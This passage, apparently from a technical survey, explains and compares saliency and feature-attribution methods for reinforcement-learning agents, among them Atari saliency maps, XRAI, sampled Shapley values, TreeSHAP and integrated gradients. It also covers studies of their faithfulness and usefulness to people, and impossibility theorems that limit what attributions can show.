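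The squares remove the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a patch supports or opposes the chosen action. The formula also counts changes that don't affect the policy. If blurring raises the scores of all six actions by 1, their probabilities stay the same, but $S$ is 3.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" tested whether saliency maps could expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reasons. The researchers trained agents to copy an expert and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. These pixels encoded the expert's most likely action for one group of agents and were random for a control group. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly showed that only the agents with useful hints depended on the hint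 pixels.

They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The students watched first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
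| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the main information the cheating agent used. The maps helped, but two in five students still didn't pick the right agent. The task was fairly easy, because the hints were in a fixed place where nothing in the game happened. A real agent might exploit an enemy's position, which a good player would also watch, so the map would look sensible.

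Maps of ordinary agents are harder to interpret. When the Pong agent was setting up a shot that its opponent could not return, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. But they blurred only the newest frame, and this agent had a memory. The ball could have seemed unimportant because the network still had information about it from earlier frames. Changing the opponent or the ball's path would have tested their conclusion.

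The diagnosis of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent was better supported. Because the map showed little response to the ghosts, the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received 0 when a ghost caught it, so it had no immediate penalty to learn from.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers for *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence.

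"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests three typical claims based on saliency maps, using ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game state directly. It argues that if an agent has learned a general concept, moving the relevant object should leave a similar pattern of saliency around it. Its maps come from plain gradients, blurring and painting out objects.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the gaps through which a ball can get behind the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which fit the claim. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell for shifts in one direction and rose for shifts in the other. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together also changed the pattern. The agent's response therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map didn't show that the agent could recognise tunnels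 in general.

The second claim was that an agent playing the maze game Amidar used the displayed score to guide its route, because the score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, randomised it or repeatedly reset it to 0. Each change altered the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but hardly affected the saliency of the score. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but not which changes to the score would do the most harm.

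The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant but weak relation between distance and saliency, and the two relations were in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, they found no relation for any of the five.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. The Amidar score experiment supports this best, because it compares the maps with what happened in the game. The other two experiments mostly compare maps with other maps. Moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball would test more directly whether the agent aims at tunnels.

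Their advice had a limited effect on later work. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that researchers still typically make maps for one trained agent in a few states and interpret them by eye.

### Which map is best depends on the test

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on deep Q-learning agents for four games. They covered each frame completely, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in order of saliency, and recorded the Q-value or the advantage of the original action. A larger area under the resulting curve is a better score. They ran the test twice, once covering the frame with black and once with random noise.

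The Pac-Man results are for two methods, occlusion and SARFA, with two versions of each. Occlusion covers a small square of the image and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. SARFA tries to separate the effect on the chosen action from effects on the other actions.

| What the test measures, and the cover | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Random map |
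|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | −0.13 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |

Black occlusion is the best method in the first row and worse than a random map in the second, although the rows differ only in what covers the hidden pixels. Each map mostly shows how sensitive the agent is to one way of hiding pixels. Standard deviations across states are often as large as the means, but the pattern also appears in other games.

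The best method also depended on which output was being explained. Occlusion did best for the Q-value with both covers, and SARFA did best for the advantage. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the on-screen score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, which is part of the Q-value but not of the advantage.

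They also randomised the agents' weights, starting with the output layer. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer directly determines the action. Measuring only the change for the chosen action, instead of summing over all actions, greatly improved the result, which suggests that the formula caused the problem, not the blurring.

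### Whether maps help people predict an agent

A saliency map can be faithful to the network and still be useless to people, so some researchers asked people to predict the agent's next move. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from plain screenshots and from object saliency maps. The agent probably made the move that was obvious to a human in many positions, so a map could add little.

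Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 people into four groups. One saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The participants predicted 14 decisions about which of four areas to attack, according to *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), which reanalysed the data. They saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so it could help them predict only later decisions. People may need both explanations to predict a choice, because a saliency map shows where the relevant objects are and the bars show what the agent expects to gain.

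Such studies are still uncommon. Of the 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning in the survey, 55 tested their method on users.

### XRAI on an 84 by 84 frame

No published study appears to run XRAI on a trained policy. The gradient-based works in the survey mostly use Grad-CAM. The discussion below therefore extrapolates from the settings that Kapishnikov and colleagues published for photographs, and it is untested on agents.

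To apply XRAI, one would first choose a single number to explain, such as the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of the runner-up. XRAI would then rank segments using the pixel attributions from all four frames. A second run with the two actions swapped would reverse the sign of every attribution, so the areas that favoured the runner-up would rank first.

The first difficulty is that XRAI can underrate small objects. It ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels, which excludes a ball of 2 by 2 pixels. It also extends each remaining segment by 5 pixels, so the background segment covers the ball. Suppose the ball's attributions sum to 0.4, and those of a brick wall of 84 by 12 pixels at the top of the screen sum to 0.2, spread evenly. After the extension, the wall averages 0.00014 per pixel. The ball's attributions are averaged over thousands of empty background pixels, which gives about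 0.00007 per pixel. XRAI would therefore rank the wall first, although the ball contributed twice as much.

Removing the minimum size would restore the ball to first place, but the 5-pixel extension would expand it to an area of about 12 by 12 pixels, 36 times its original size. The agent's choice matters most when the ball is about to hit the paddle, but the map would be least precise then because this area would also include part of the paddle.

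Enlarging the frame before segmentation would help with both settings. At four times the width and height, the ball has 64 pixels, enough to meet the minimum, and the extended segment covers only about 20 pixels of the original frame. Smaller segments would also help. Huber and colleagues used the same segmentation algorithm as XRAI when they tuned LIME, which also works on segments, for Atari agents. They got their best results with scale settings of 1 or 21 and minimum sizes of 0 to 4 pixels, whereas XRAI uses scales of 50 to 1,200.

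Motion also causes a problem if XRAI takes its segments from the newest frame. The ball's segment then covers only its latest position, so attributions for its earlier positions, which indicate its direction, fall mostly in the background. Avoiding this would require segmenting each frame separately or joining the ball's positions in the four frames into one segment.

The black baseline is also a poor fit. It would give no attribution to the black background of many Atari games. That seems reasonable for empty space, but a tunnel in Breakout consists of missing bricks, so it is also black and would get no attribution even if the agent aimed at it. XRAI's second baseline, a white screen, would give the tunnel some attribution. However, the path from white to the real frame changes almost the whole screen and passes through images unlike anything in the game, which could add noise to thousands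 of background pixels. A better baseline for Breakout might be the opening screen without the ball. Its wall is complete, so a tunnel would differ from the baseline and could receive attribution.

A classifier usually gives a blank picture a low probability for any one class, but a policy has to choose an action even for a blank screen. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes predicted a higher return for a fully covered frame than for the real one. With the covered frame as the baseline, the attributions for the real frame would then have a negative sum.

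A video of XRAI maps could also mislead viewers. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applied XRAI to a model of phone screens, warns that XRAI values can't be compared between inputs. An enemy may therefore look brighter in one frame's map than in the previous one without having more influence on the agent.

### Objects, patches and learned masks

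Treating whole objects as features avoids most of these problems. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) find objects by comparing the screen with small template pictures. They then paint out one object at a time in the background colour and record the drop in the Q-value. They call an object "good" if removing it lowers the Q-value and "bad" if removing it raises the Q-value. The ghost at the junction would be bad by this definition, which correctly describes its effect on the predicted return but doesn't explain the move.

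Painting out one object at a time can give a score of zero to objects that matter, just as hiding one value at a time does in "1 OR 1". If either of two ghosts is enough to keep Pac-Man out of a corridor, painting out one may change nothing, in which case both ghosts get zero.

Exact Shapley values are practical for an Atari agent when the players are the objects on the screen. Ten objects form 1,024 coalitions, and each takes one run of the network. The many dots in Pac-Man can count as a single player. To leave an object out of a coalition, the program has to paint over it in all four input frames, and some of the resulting screens, such as a maze without ghosts, may never occur in the game. If there are no templates for the objects, square patches can be the players instead. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels give 36 players, which form too many coalitions to enumerate, but sampling or a trained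 network like FastSHAP can estimate the values. If a patch contains both the ball and the paddle, their contributions can't be separated.

Another approach is to train a network to find the important pixels. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) looks for the smallest area that preserves the agent's behaviour. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, extend this idea to a separate mask for every action. Their method, VisionMask, produces a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel and shows the agent the frame

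$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\,r,$$

where $x$ is the pixel's original value and $r$ a replacement value. Training rewards masks that make the agent choose the intended action. It also requires that the agent have no clear preference when it sees only the remaining pixels, and it penalises large masks.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose the same action for the frame masked by VisionMask as for the original in 95.9% of the test states, compared with 80.5% for RISE, which averages over random masks, and 16.9% for Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. VisionMask had the highest score in all six environments. Its training optimises something close to this score, while the blurring method was not designed to produce masks that preserve the action. A trained mask can also shade the picture in ways that push the agent towards an action, so a high score doesn't prove that the original pixels had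 the same effect.

Zuo and colleagues also tested the replacement value $r$. Adding the most important pixels first gave a score of 67.5 when $r$ was the game's background and 51.7 when it was black. Black did better in a deletion test, where lower is better, scoring 16.8 against 20.4 for the background.

Of 63 people who saw VisionMask's maps, over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. The study didn't test whether they could predict the agent's actions, so this finding doesn't contradict the weaker results of the prediction studies.

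### Robots and cars

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each movement is several numbers, such as the speeds of an arm in different directions, but a gradient map explains only one number. *STAR* (2026) solves this by holding the direction of the chosen movement fixed and explaining how strongly the policy moves in that direction.

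For example, if the policy outputs the movement (3, 4), the fixed direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the explained number is 5. If the output without a cup in view would be (3, 0), the number falls to 1.8, so the cup contributes 3.2. But if removing an object changed the output to (−1, 7), the number would stay at 5 even though the arm would move somewhere else. An object that only shifts the movement at right angles to the fixed direction can therefore seem irrelevant.

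*TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned path of a car with seven cameras. It compares two versions of the model, and in one view only one version shows a clear attribution around a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at the front left. The comparison is by eye, so it suggests a difference between the models but doesn't establish one. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses maps to explain why a driving policy trained in simulation works on real roads, but warns that a plausible map doesn't guarantee successful control.

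Other studies look at attention weights, which show how much a network reads from each part of its input. In *VLA-Trace* (2026), a robot's attention moved from the stove to the coffee pot as the robot went from turning on the stove to putting the pot on it. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) found that driving agents penalized in training for getting too close to other road users generally paid more attention to them, even when there was no danger of a collision. Attention weights aren't attributions, because a network can read information and then make little use of it.

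*GRAF-VLA* (2026) tests its maps by covering or revealing the highest-ranked parts of the camera image while the robot works and recording how often the robot succeeds. On the Meta-World collection of 50 simulated tasks, its gradient-based maps were the most faithful of those compared, but they also highlighted corners of the image that had nothing to do with the task. *GRAF-VLA* attributes this to the tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole image in patches that show little of interest. A highlighted corner may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the image.

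Covering part of one image also misses effects that build up over time. A robot that misjudges a cup's position by a centimetre may recover, or it may knock the cup over ten steps later. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore interferes with one type of input (camera images, measurements of the robot's own position or the written instruction) during one phase of a task, then lets the robot continue to the end. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important type of input changed from one phase to another. This method identified the information needed for success more faithfully than measuring the immediate change in the robot's action.

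## What the three methods assume and what their outputs mean

Sampled Shapley values, TreeSHAP and XRAI describe one output of an unchanged policy, whereas interfering with a robot during a task shows what happens when information is missing. The table compares the three methods for $n$ features, $m$ sampled orderings, and $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$.

| | Sampled Shapley values | TreeSHAP | XRAI |
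|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs only | The tests, leaf outputs and counts of every tree | Gradients |
| Unit explained | A feature, or any group of features chosen as a player | A feature | A segment of the image |
| Missing inputs | Any rule the user chooses, often a baseline or background data | Path-dependent or interventional | A gradual change from a black and a white image |
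| Exactness | Random error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Exact apart from rounding | Numerical error in the pixel attributions |
| Cost of one explanation | $m(n+1)$ evaluations of the characteristic function | $O(TLD^2)$ for the original path-dependent version | About 100 gradients (50 steps for each baseline), plus the segmentation |
| Output | Signed amounts | Signed amounts | A ranking |
| Completeness | Holds even for one ordering | Holds for the trees' combined score | Holds approximately for the pixels but not for the ranking |

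"Exact" here means only that a method correctly computes the quantity it defines, so the path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP can both be exact and still give different values.

All three methods need less computation than the full Shapley formula. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) puts the number of marginal contributions in that formula at $n2^{n-1}$, which is 32 for the four features of the pole and cart and about 10.5 million for 20 features. Sampling and TreeSHAP are still meant to give the Shapley value, but the integrated gradients inside XRAI compute a different quantity.

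### The same total, divided differently

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features. For example, the function $f=x_1x_2^2$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), so the attributions must sum to 1. The output is 0 if either feature is 0, so whichever feature changes from 0 to 1 second gets the whole 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orderings, so both have a Shapley value of 1/2.

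Integrated gradients follow the straight line on which both features equal $\alpha$. The gradient is $x_2^2=\alpha^2$ for the first feature and $2x_1x_2=2\alpha^2$ for the second, so

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23.$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the general rule for a product of powers measured from the baseline. The Shapley value divides the output equally among the features in the product, while integrated gradients divide it in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, integrated gradients therefore give 100/101 of the output to $x_1$.

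Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, give no credit to unused features and treat interchangeable features equally. The proof that only the Shapley value meets these requirements still holds, because it covers only features that are either present or absent. In those terms, the two features of $x_1x_2^2$ are interchangeable. Integrated gradients also use the values between absent and present, where the output rises twice as fast with the second feature as with the first.

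*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) calls the equal split "intuitively incorrect" for $x_1^{100}x_2$ because it ignores the form of the function. For $x_1x_2^2$, the unequal split reflects the output's greater sensitivity to $x_2$. At (1, 1), raising $x_2$ by 1% raises the output by about 2%, while raising $x_1$ by 1% raises the output by 1%. But the unequal split depends on how one measures the inputs. Suppose an engineer supplies $u=x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$ and removes the squaring from the policy. The system behaves as before, but its output is now written as $x_1u$, so integrated gradients give each feature 1/2, while the Shapley values stay the same.

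Such differences are common with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

### Why XRAI's ranking is not the Shapley value of its regions

XRAI scores a region of an image by adding up its pixels' integrated gradients and dividing by the number of pixels. It doesn't compute Shapley values with the regions as players, and it never runs the network with one region present and another absent. Both the sum and the division can make a region's score differ from its Shapley value.

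Suppose a picture shows two white squares on a black background. Square A measures 10 by 10 pixels and square B measures 20 by 20. The output is $x_1x_2^2$, where $x_1$ is the average brightness of A and $x_2$ is that of B. With a black baseline, the results are:

| | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the region | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average per pixel | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
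| Place in XRAI's ranking | First | Second |

A and B have equal Shapley values, integrated gradients attribute more to B, and XRAI ranks A first. XRAI uses a white baseline, which halves all the pixel attributions because the squares are already white, and a 5-pixel extension, which lowers both averages, but neither changes the order. If B shrank to the size of A, its average would rise to 0.0067 and XRAI would rank it first, although the output and both Shapley values would stay the same.

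The Shapley value also needs a fixed list of separate players, but in XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues use overlapping segments, so a segment's score depends on which of its pixels are still available. Someone who wants Shapley values for regions can choose regions that don't overlap, treat them as the players and sample their orderings.

### Google Cloud's explanation service

Google Cloud has offered sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients and XRAI side by side in a service called Vertex Explainable AI. Its parent product, Vertex AI, Google Cloud is now making part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud recommends the methods for different models and data:

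| Method | Recommended models | Recommended data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley | Models without usable gradients, such as ensembles of trees and neural networks | Tables |
| Integrated gradients | Neural networks, especially those with many features | Tables, and low-contrast images such as X-rays |
| XRAI | Models that take images | Natural images, especially scenes with several objects |

Sampled Shapley also works on neural networks, but Google Cloud considers it more computationally intensive than necessary for them. Google Cloud's advice on XRAI suits images from a car's camera better than Atari screens. It also says that XRAI works poorly on very tall or very wide images, such as panoramas, and that very large images can slow it down.

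The same documentation states that the methods "approximate the Shapley value" and that more steps make integrated gradients and XRAI more precise. In the example of $x_1x_2^2$, more steps bring the second feature's integrated gradients attribution closer to 2/3, not to its Shapley value of 1/2. The statement is reasonable for integrated gradients if "the Shapley value" includes the Aumann-Shapley value, but it doesn't fit XRAI's ranking, which contains no amounts that could approximate Shapley values.

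Google Cloud's documentation is more careful about other limits. It warns that an attribution applies to one prediction, may not reflect the model's general behaviour, and can change a great deal with the baseline. It also warns that attributions can't reveal relationships in the world beyond the patterns the model has learned, or establish that a model is fair or sound. But it goes too far in saying that a strong or absent attribution shows whether the model is using a feature. In the controller with two switches, switch A had an attribution of 0 even though turning it on guaranteed the output.

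Google's data-analysis service, BigQuery, uses TreeSHAP for boosted trees and random forests, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*. If a user moves the same model to the Agent Platform, the platform uses sampled Shapley values instead. The attributions can then change even though the model hasn't, because of sampling error and possibly a different reference.

As of December 2026, Vertex Explainable AI still offers XRAI, but Google Cloud deprecated the service on March 16, 2026, and plans to shut it down on March 16, 2027. Google Cloud has stopped adding features to it and suggests the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as alternatives. Neither library includes XRAI, so users who want to keep using it will need another implementation, such as the code that Kapishnikov and colleagues published.

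### An impossibility theorem

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models this reading is no more reliable than guessing. The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- The method satisfies completeness, with the average output over the baseline data as the reference.
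- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline data outside the range of interest. It further assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

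Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output falls or rises when a feature increases. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both refer to the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

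No rule for interpreting the attributions can do better than a coin flip, which reaches this limit with a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2.

Two policies can give a feature the same attribution but respond differently when it changes, even if it is their only feature. For example, two policies might each set a braking force from one sensor reading, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. Policy A applies a force equal to the reading. Policy B's force rises by 2 per unit until the reading is 0.75, then falls by 2 per unit. Both apply a force of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current reading, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. If the reading increases to 1.1, A's force rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1.

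With several features, one can add up functions like these, one for each feature. Linearity keeps their attributions separate, so any local behaviour can occur with any list of attributions. The theorem therefore also covers conclusions drawn from the whole list, including rankings. XRAI ranks regions using integrated gradients and a segmentation that doesn't depend on the network, so its rankings have the same problem even though they leave out the attribution amounts.

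SHAP and integrated gradients have the two properties, and the theorem limits what people can infer from their results. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which is a different claim.

### What the theorem rules out in practice

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is recourse, which means working out whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as a loan. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output. The second is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that affects a medical classifier's output. A model can depend on a feature whose attribution is zero.

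They also criticise a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The criticism is fair, since a criterion's effects in different combinations can cancel out. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it needs inputs that can take more than a few values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't.

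A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered functions such as $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1/2, then by completeness the attribution is $a/2-1$, while the slope of the function is $2a-1$. When $a$ is between 1/2 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time, the attribution is negative although the output rises with $x$, even in this simple family of functions.

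They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. For 20 inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests of recourse and spurious features. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on the images.

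The image results have limited bearing on XRAI because the researchers changed single pixels, which usually have little effect on a classifier. They didn't test whether attributions summed over a region predict the effect of changing that region.

### What escapes it

The theorem doesn't apply to models that are too simple, such as linear ones. In a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients correctly show which way the output moves, if one accounts for whether the feature is above or below its reference. Plain gradients are reliable for any smooth model if the change is small enough. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which SVERL normally uses, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

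The most general way around the theorem is to change the input and run the model. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of a feature, and an engineer wants to know whether the output differs from 0 by at least 0.01 anywhere as the feature rises by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must be nonzero over at least a fifth of that range. Each randomly chosen value then has at least a 20% chance of revealing the difference, and 11 values have a chance of over 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test needs roughly 20,000 runs.

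The theorem applies even to functions with few linear pieces, such as policy B above, which has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) still dismisses it as unsurprising, on the grounds that a linear summary obviously can't capture a function with many linear pieces. The paper proves its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead of individual ones.

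Trees need a separate analysis because their outputs jump instead of varying smoothly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that interventional SHAP is informative for trees when their depth is limited and uninformative when it is unlimited.

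This is because of the mixtures that the interventional rule creates. Apart from the average output, the attributions depend only on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate every sampled input in a tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, and can then give the sample any outputs without changing the attributions. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can't do this once the sample is large enough.

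"Informative" is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single pattern satisfies it. The negative result applies to someone who sees only the prediction and its attributions, but an engineer who runs TreeSHAP already has the tree and can read its tests or run it on other states.

Günther and colleagues also studied rules that give a range for some of the features and state what share of the inputs in that range get the same decision. A rule with a share of 100% is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but one with a share of 99% is uninformative because the exceptions could be anywhere in the range.

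Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of strongly correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. If two of them have equal effects in the data, then for every model in which one ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does. The proof extends to conditional Shapley values, although these can settle the order when the effects differ. In the paper's experiments with equal effects, the order flipped nearly half the time for both versions of SHAP tested, neither of which computed true conditional values. This makes the ranking unreliable as evidence about the data, but a flip can still be a correct explanation of a particular policy, because one trained policy may rely on the first feature and another on the second.

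All of these results concern honest models, but someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions are misleading.

### Which questions need an experiment

An attribution answers the question in its definition, and other questions about a policy need other methods:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much does each reading account for in the difference between this action's probability and its reference level? | Sampled Shapley values, or TreeSHAP if the policy is itself a tree and not a surrogate |
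| How much does seeing each reading in this state add to the expected return? | Shapley values of the return, exact or estimated |
| Which areas of a camera image have the highest attribution per pixel? | XRAI |
| Which readings guarantee the action? | A search for a minimal sufficient set |
| Would a slightly different reading change the action? | Run the policy on the changed state |
| Would the agent still succeed if a sensor failed? | Disable the sensor and run whole episodes |
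| Did a penalty in training make the agent watch pedestrians? | Train agents with and without the penalty |

An attribution may not show whether a small change in the input would change the action. For example, the pole policy pushes right if the angle and the velocity are both above 0, so its attributions are the same whether the pole leans by 0.1 degrees or by 7. A sensor error of 0.2 degrees could reverse the push at 0.1 degrees but not at 7. Running the policy once on the altered angle would show whether the push reverses.

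A single run can't show whether the pole would then fall. One wrong push changes the next state, and the policy may correct the error or make it worse. To measure the error's effect, the engineer has to introduce it in a simulator, let the policy continue and compare returns over many episodes. Attributions can help decide which sensor to test first.
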